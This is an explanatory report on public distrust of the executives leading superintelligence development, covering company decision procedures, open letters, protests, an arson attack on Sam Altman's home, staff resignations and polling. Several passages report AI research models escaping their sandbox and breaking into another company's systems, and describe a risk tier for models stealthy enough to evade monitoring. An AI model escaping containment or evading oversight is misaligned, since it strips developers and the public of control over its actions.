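# Public concern about the technology executives who lead the development of superintelligence

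## The companies, their leaders and what those leaders decide

A handful of companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best people at almost every mental task. A few executives at those companies decide how the work proceeds. Many people distrust these executives, and others think that nobody, however trustworthy, should hold such power. Both complaints depend on what the executives control.

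### The technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, a level short of superintelligence. Companies set different thresholds for it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in its charter of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quoted when the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. This definition covers paid work and leaves out much of what people do with their minds. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company did not officially call Astra AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal opinion.

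Superintelligence has no agreed test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a rulebook for meeting the company's legal duties, comes close to one in its top tier for "loss of control". A model in that tier is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI marks most of the loss-of-control scale as exploratory.

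Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend, and making a system more capable does not automatically align it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has since written that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

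In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, which plan and carry out the steps toward a user's goal by operating software themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes that AI went in only four years from barely writing one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. OpenAI's Astra uses browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as an office worker would. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, explains that with the right tools the model can also find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Agents also work in large groups, and OpenAI put 10,000 of them on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

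### The companies and the people who run them

Frontier companies train the most capable AI models of the day. Most of the argument is about five American ones, and "AI leaders" refers to their chief executives and founders.

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now expects to go public in 2027. Amodei left OpenAI and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Sundar Pichai heads Google. Under him, Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, brought in Alexandr Wang in 2025 to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

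The ownership of Elon Musk's AI company keeps changing. Musk founded xAI as a separate business and merged it early in 2026 with SpaceX, his rocket company. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), though most people still say xAI. SpaceX has traded publicly since June, and Musk holds 84% of the votes, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an analyst's newsletter. By October, a further merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, was under discussion. Musk argued that it would bring closer cooperation on chips, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). Parekh estimated that Musk could hold about 74% of the votes in the combined company.

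These leaders' motives are harder to establish than their holdings. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses the journalist Kevin Roose's book on three of them. It portrays Altman as a gifted seller with an unshakable belief in scaling, the idea that bigger models trained with more computing power keep getting better. Amodei identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, pressed America to build the bomb before Germany could, and then fought to restrain its use. Hassabis had expected AI to be developed in a laboratory governed by scientists and world leaders, and shown to the public only after the big problems were solved, but he now has to compete in a race he did not want. These are one journalist's portraits, reported second hand, and deserve only limited weight. VandeHei also describes Amodei as believing that he must get there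 "before the reckless do", though VandeHei cannot tell whether the reckless are China or Altman. A leader who believes this has a reason to hurry, however cautious he is.

### What they decide

The earliest decision is when to train a stronger model. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, but *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh) points out that the limits he proposed depended on the whole industry moving together. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers his sequel of November 30, in which he announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January,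 to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage, in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By contrast, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test it.

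Leaders also choose when to release a model, and to whom. OpenAI released Astra in phases and reserves some of its cyberdefense and life-science capabilities for users it has vetted, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. In a May 25 post reprinted in PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*, Musk wrote that a new version of xAI's Grok model had finished training, that "Evals look good" (evals are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), and that the public would have it in two to three weeks. He also wrote that reinforcement learning was still days from starting, so he had announced a release date before the finished model could be tested.

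Company leaders also decide how much risk to accept, and OpenAI's two rulebooks set different thresholds. Its main safety rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The later rulebook, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, it admits the change publicly, and its protections stay stronger than the rival's. Caution also takes computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that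 OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs.

The last decision is what to tell the public. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases but may redact them to protect safety or trade secrets. Any employee may propose disclosing an incident, and an internal committee decides when opinions differ. Outsiders therefore judge the leaders largely on evidence that the leaders' own companies select. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses all twelve against 65 criteria and notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a means of accountability. Full accountability, however, means having to answer to someone who can demand information, overrule a decision or remove the person who made it.

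### One release, from training to launch

Astra is a good case to follow, because OpenAI has put in writing who decides what.

On August 18, 2026, while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that the model might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework. The April 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. By August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Changes to it go through the same process as other safety decisions, so the chief executive has the final say over both the rules and how they are applied, unless the board intervenes.

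Staff can stop a training run, and so can automatic monitors if a model reaches the internet. Management then decides whether to resume it. In late September, after Astra's launch, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as a goal the company is working toward, with an unfinished framework.

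Next, the company's own employees use the model. This step gets less attention than public release and perhaps deserves more, since the model can now reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, requires a model to pass a safety review before this step, with tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. 日本時事新聞 reported that the company can stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. This procedure is stricter than the one Astra went through.

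Before a public release, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and the safeguards. It can recommend launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones, but it cannot block a launch. The chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints the group's members, can decide without it, and is responsible for what OpenAI calls "accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions". The only check above him is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information and reverse a decision.

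On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that it required stronger safeguards. The company launched Astra two days later. That gave people outside OpenAI two days to react to a finding that, by the company's own definition, meant a qualitatively new route to severe harm. The short gap does not prove that OpenAI rushed the launch, because it had been testing Astra for weeks.

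Outsiders take part mostly as advisers. OpenAI may consult independent experts, and since November it has invited four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, describes this experiment. California and European Union laws require OpenAI to document its methods and report certain serious incidents. But under the company's own rules, everyone who can block a launch is an executive or a director.

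### Four worries

Critics of this arrangement have different objections, and much of the argument about AI leaders goes wrong because one side answers a worry the other does not have.

One worry is that a particular leader is dishonest or reckless. A better chief executive should satisfy anyone who has only this worry. VandeHei writes that "countless former colleagues" of Altman complain that he tells different people different things, but VandeHei names none of them and prints no reply from Altman. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team remains. Amodei faces milder criticism. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other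 times it doesn't. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei at length, and in it he concedes "many mistakes" but defends the record as a whole.

Appointing a better chief executive would not reassure people who fear the concentration of power, in which a few people can impose decisions on everyone else without effective checks. The power to accept residual risk comes with the job, so even a chief executive with the best intentions would pass it on to a successor. Amodei has argued that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. He means this as encouragement, but it is also a strong reason to care who makes those choices.

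Others fear that no leader, good or bad, will be able to control the technology. Umoh reported that Altman has acknowledged that AI could escape human control. If that is the main danger, even a wise executive or an elected assembly could lose control of a model. People disagree about how much good management can reduce this risk. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Efforts to prevent loss of control can also concentrate power. Handing all frontier work to one careful developer might end the race, but would leave that developer with no rival to check it.

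The risk from superintelligence falls on billions of people who never agreed to it. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei accepts that the risk can never be exactly zero, so some will remain however well the companies behave. A developer could fairly answer that nuclear power stations are also built without asking the whole world, but a public authority licenses those stations and can refuse.

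## Calls for accountability, from open letters to protest

### A pause

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). FLI, a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 on technologies that could endanger humanity, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to cover all the key companies. If they could not arrange one quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose it.

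FLI objected to tech executives making certain decisions about AI, largely regardless of their character. These decisions included whether to automate all jobs and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. FLI wrote, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." OpenAI's founders had themselves worried in 2015 about a single company controlling AGI. FLI also replied "That point is now" to a more recent OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems.

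Companies and independent experts would use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for the harm AI causes. Six months might have been enough to start this work, but governments rarely set up a regulator that fast.

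The letter drew 31,810 signatures. The Guardian named Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. Musk had registered xAI as a company earlier that month, and he announced it in July.

No company paused. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded FLI and organized the letter, told The Guardian six months later that he had never expected the companies to stop, because they were competing too hard. He said many corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause but could not stop alone. They may well have been right that they could not, and Amodei made much the same argument in public in 2026. The position is also comfortable, because it lets a leader favor a pause without giving anything up. Since the conversations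 were private, outsiders cannot tell how many of those leaders meant it.

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis themselves signed a warning, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published the statement, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

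The statement included no demands of anyone in particular, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve new training runs. But critics no longer had to show that human extinction was a respectable concern, because the people building the technology had signed the statement.

### The right to speak

The next demand came from inside the companies and concerned contracts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign.

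Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it to do so, which he had not known about. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. His signature made him responsible for the terms, even if he had not read every clause. Within days OpenAI released former employees from their promise not to criticize the company, except where it had made the same promise to them.

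On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that the companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and the weakness of their safeguards, but have to share only a little of this information with governments and none with the public. They also doubted that companies could fix the problem with their own governance structures, given how much money they stood to make by avoiding oversight. Until governments oversee the companies, they wrote, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Ordinary whistleblower law gave these employees little help because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved none.

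They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish critics by interfering with money they have earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns in public so long as they protect trade secrets.
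4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, since it leaves employees to judge when the other channels have failed. The signatories tried to soften it by agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Without such a process, they thought staff should be free to go to the public.

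VentureBeat counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the letter's signatories. All four who still worked there withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier company to sign openly. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the neural networks behind today's models, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

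OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already ran an anonymous hotline, but it did not adopt the four principles as written. In 2025, California passed a law that protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which covers part of what the signatories wanted.

The letter asked for less than FLI had. It would not have required any company to stop training anything, and executives would have kept all their decision-making power. But outsiders would have learned more about executives' decisions, and without that information they can hardly judge whether to overrule or remove a leader.

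### The "OpenAI Files"

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled the "OpenAI Files", which they described as the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leaders and culture (Fortune, 2025). The groups wanted reforms that would bring ethical leadership and public accountability. They also opposed OpenAI's planned restructuring, which they believed would weaken its legal obligations.

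The Files were far more personal than the earlier letters. In its press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the Tech Oversight Project accused Altman of having "repeatedly lied" to board members and called OpenAI an "unaccountable Big Tech giant". The groups cited hundreds of sources, many of them press reports, court filings and earlier open letters. The collection is only as reliable as those documents, but readers can look them up.

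Later in 2025, as part of its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project for information about its funding, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing some of its critics. The Midas Project denied taking money from him and called the subpoena intimidation. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that formally kept its nonprofit in control.

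### A prohibition

FLI followed in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no time limit. The ban would stay until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. FLI also requires "strong public buy-in", so expert agreement alone would not be enough to lift the ban.

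FLI did not say how many scientists make a broad consensus, whether public buy-in means a vote, a law or a good result in an opinion poll, or who would enforce the ban. These omissions would make the statement unworkable as a law, but FLI's stated aim was the smaller one of publicizing how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A short text suits that aim because people who agree on little else can sign it, though two signatories may have quite different bans in mind.

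In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians of the left and right. Prince Harry also signed. FLI complained in its announcement that companies were pursuing a dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cited the organizers' own poll, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo.

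The number of signatures is less clear. The Center for AI Safety put it at more than 50,000 soon after publication. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. In August FLI's list of its open letters showed 134,015 for the same statement. The total could have grown that much in a few weeks, but more likely one counter was out of date or the two counted different things. The evidence supports only a range of about 71,000 to 134,000.

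Whether the 2025 statement's "prohibition" is stricter than the 2023 letter's "pause", as the words suggest, depends on what counts as developing superintelligence. The letter would have immediately stopped the training of every model larger than GPT-4 that companies had in preparation. The statement sets its limit at an ability that no model had, so a company could say it supported the ban, train a stronger model every few months, and maintain that each one fell short of superintelligence. FLI would answer that the leading companies openly aim at superintelligence, so their present work already counts as developing it. On that reading, the statement would halt a large part of the industry.

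None of the leaders of the frontier companies signed the call to stop building superintelligence until scientists and the public were ready. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had been willing to agree in 2023 that AI might cause extinction, but agreeing to stop would have required them to give up much more.

FLI also helped gather a coalition with wider complaints. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) announced in March that conservative, progressive and civil society groups had agreed on shared principles, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The coalition objected to companies replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions". It wanted AI that helps people do more and protects their dignity and liberty, which people could support even if they thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

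### On the street

Protesters began gathering outside AI companies in 2023. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded that year, holds legal demonstrations and lobbies politicians for an international treaty to halt the training of more powerful models. Some of its demands are much narrower. In June 2025, supporters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. They accused the company of breaking a promise made at the 2024 Seoul summit by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

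Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AGI and uses civil disobedience to press for it. Its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

In September 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, who had taken part in Stop AI's blockades, sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and called on Amodei to end the race. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held their strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked Hassabis for a modest commitment, a public statement that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. The promise would have bound DeepMind only if its rivals made it as well, which directly addressed the excuse that Tegmark had heard from corporate leaders in 2023. The strikers ended their fasts without getting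 the commitments they had asked for.

On November 3, 2025, Altman was on stage in a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a man walked up to hand him a subpoena. The man was an investigator for the city's public defender, whose office was defending Stop AI members against charges over the blockades and wanted Altman as a witness. The office told reporters that it had already tried to deliver the subpoena in other ways.

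Stop AI celebrated the subpoena and hoped that a jury of ordinary people would get to consider whether AI threatens human extinction. The subpoena differed from everything the campaigners had tried before, because a court can punish a witness who ignores one. But its reach was small, because the criminal case was about blocked doors and a judge would decide which questions were relevant. Altman would not have had to explain his company's training plans merely because the defendants wanted to hear about them.

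### The attack on Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. According to the FBI affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the same man reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m., struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying more incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document.

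The allegation about Moreno-Gama's motive rests mainly on that document. The affidavit alleges that he used the first part to say he had killed or tried to kill Altman, to urge others to commit such crimes, and to list names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part dealt with "our impending extinction" from AI, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Such an affidavit sets out only what the FBI needs to justify an arrest, so it leaves out whatever might help the defense.

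Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes firebombs. California prosecutors added charges of attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The federal prosecutor Craig Missakian promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The Associated Press quoted the promise without this condition.

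Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told the Associated Press that Moreno-Gama had been advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and had acted in a mental health crisis. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

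On July 8 a judge set an August 19 date for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. After the July hearing, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) quotes Ward criticizing the prosecution's account as false and too simple. She told reporters that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense was not seeking it at that stage. No court had yet tested the evidence, and the law presumes him innocent.

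The campaigners condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. None of his roughly 34 messages there contained an explicit call to violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

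Altman published a family photograph a few hours after the attack, hoping it would deter the next person. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The New Yorker had published a long investigation of him and OpenAI only days before, which raised the question of whether harsh words had helped cause the attack.

Little evidence supports blaming the article for the attack, and any influence it had would have come late. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's forum two years before the article appeared, and according to Maxwell, he was in a San Francisco hotel four days before the attack. The affidavit quotes his fears of extinction but does not mention the magazine.

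Talk of extinction is harder to dismiss as an influence, because the document is full of it. But protesters were not the only people who used this language, as Altman himself had signed a public warning of extinction. Warning that a technology may kill everyone also differs from calling for the people who make it to be killed, which neither FLI nor PauseAI had done. Ward's explanation, psychosis, does not settle the question either, because a psychotic person may still take ideas from the arguments around him. But it does make it much harder to say that calmer words would have prevented the attack. Campaigners can reasonably take from Altman's request a duty to reject violence clearly and to watch their own forums, and PauseAI appears to have done some of both.

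### Self-improving AI, and the people who left

By the autumn of 2026, campaigners had found a more immediate target than superintelligence. They wanted to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds its own successor. In September a group of heads of state issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". FLI's policy director responded on September 28 with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Companies could always answer the 2025 statement by insisting that their latest model was not superintelligence. The new demand repaired this weakness, because companies cannot easily deny that their models write their code.

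A statement published in November targeted a single company. FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced that the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman and several Nobel laureates and Fields medallists, among others, had signed a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Aguirre, who also signed, wanted Anthropic to stop its work on self-improvement immediately and push for a law that would also bind its competitors. Tegmark called the company the "most guilty" in the industry and accused it of being two-faced, warning the public while courting investors.

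FLI had evidence for its criticism of Anthropic. In the filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code, and that the company might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as a dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. FLI also cited a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's AI development had nearly doubled in speed, and pointed out that the company had dropped an earlier promise to pause unsafe development.

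The charge that Amodei is two-faced goes further than this evidence supports. A leaked 2023 pitch to investors fits the charge, but Anthropic listed both the danger and the advantage in its stock market filing, which is public. Amodei had also written in September that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He may be wrong to pursue it, and his critics can fairly ask what "if at all" means at a company that is already doing it. They would then be accusing him of acting against his own warnings, which is a serious charge even if he does not hide what he does. Twelve days after the statement, he announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, though he did not present it as a concession to critics. Readers may want to consider that two of the signatories, Igor Babuschkin of xAI and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, had co-founded other AI companies.

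While these statements were circulating, some of the companies' own staff gave up on changing the companies from inside. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned of human extinction and thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. FLI quoted this against Anthropic in November but left out his view that current models pose little risk.

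By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. Digital Market Reports, in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), quotes him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson's departure deserves attention because he knew better than almost anyone how the company produced its safety reports. But others can check his one-word judgment of its culture only if he or his former colleagues supply details.

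On October 8, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A day later, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", an account the researchers dispute.

Two years earlier Bengio had endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter, whose signatories wanted employees to be able to speak without losing their money or their jobs. His new advice to leave fits badly with that letter's reasoning, because if employees are among the few people who can tell the public what happens inside, each departure removes a potential witness. However, those who stay give the company their skill and reputation, and may be ignored by everyone with the power to stop a training run. Bengio's advice makes most sense for people who have already tried and failed to change a decision, while the case for staying is stronger for someone who can still see the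 test results and is willing to report them.

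## What surveys show about trust in AI's leaders

People who sign open letters, blockade offices or resign from AI companies are a small, committed minority. Surveys better show what everyone else thinks, but most cover only AI or the companies, not their leaders. The results may not reflect opinions of the leaders, because someone who worries about AI may still think well of Anthropic or not know who runs it.

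### Nine names

In August 2026, the business news channel CNBC and the youth research company Generation Lab published a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. According to Wilkins (2026) in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, the pollsters named nine executives and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" For each executive, a majority chose "don't trust". The share was lowest for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, at 65%, and highest for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI to armies and governments, at 81%.

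The figures for the heads of the frontier companies fell in between. Wilkins gives 71% for Zuckerberg and 70% for Musk, and TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* gives 75% for both Pichai and Amodei. Hassabis was not on the list.

Accounts of the survey differ on Altman. Wilkins reports that 69% distrust him, which is consistent with TechSpot's report that 31% trust him, but Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts distrust at about 75%. Gizmodo's figure is probably an error, because it rounded most of its numbers to the nearest five, and 69 would round to 70. Chance can move a result by about three points either way in a sample of this size, so the order of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg means little, though the gap between Nadella and Karp is real.

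A bigger problem is that the published shares for trust and distrust add up to 100%, so the pollsters either offered no "don't know" option or left those answers out of the percentages. Many respondents probably needed that option. In April 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 US adults for their opinion of several technology executives and let them answer that they were not familiar with the person. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% gave that answer about Altman, and its *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that 50% did so about Amodei. The table compares Verasight's results with CNBC's for four leaders, including Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

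| Leader | Distrust, ages 18 to 34 (CNBC, August) | Unfavorable, all adults (Verasight, April) | Favorable, all adults | Not familiar, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 69% | 28% | 18% | 31% |
| Amodei | about 75% | 13% | 12% | 50% |
| Huang | about 70% | 12% | 18% | 45% |
| Musk | 70% | 47% | 34% | 2% |

Adults who had an opinion of Amodei split almost evenly, and Verasight found that more people viewed Huang favorably than unfavorably. Yet about seven in ten young people in the CNBC survey distrusted Huang. Age and the four months between the surveys may explain some of the difference. Some people may also like an executive but doubt that he will act responsibly. But the lack of a "don't know" option probably explains a good deal, since people who have never heard of an executive have no reason to say they trust him. The CNBC result therefore doesn't show that three-quarters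 of young Americans have considered Amodei's conduct and disapproved of it.

Distrust of Musk is more meaningful than distrust of less well-known executives, because almost everyone knows who he is. But the form of the question can affect his ratings. When Verasight offered a neutral answer, 16% chose it, 34% viewed him favorably and 47% unfavorably. Two months later, a survey of 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2026), with no neutral answer, found 42% favorable and 48% unfavorable. A year earlier, the same pollster had found that slightly more voters viewed him favorably than unfavorably.

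None of these questions about Musk mentioned AI, and people also know him for cars, rockets, the social network X and his politics. An earlier survey, Navigator Research's *Americans View Tech CEO Influence in the Trump Administration as a Negative*, shows how much politics can matter. In it, 83% of Democrats but only 20% of Republicans thought the influence of Musk and other technology chiefs on the administration was a bad thing.

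Obscurity can also make a leader look more popular than he is. In June 2025, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), one of the groups behind the "OpenAI Files", published a poll in which 74% disapproved of Zuckerberg and 55% of Pichai. The group's net scores imply that about 15% approved of Zuckerberg and 17% of Pichai, so Pichai's disapproval was lower mainly because more people had no view of him.

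### The companies

A company can have a much better reputation than its chief executive. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible brands. Three months later, about 75% of CNBC's young respondents said they did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so they do not show that anyone admires Anthropic and distrusts Amodei, but they do show that neither result can substitute for the other.

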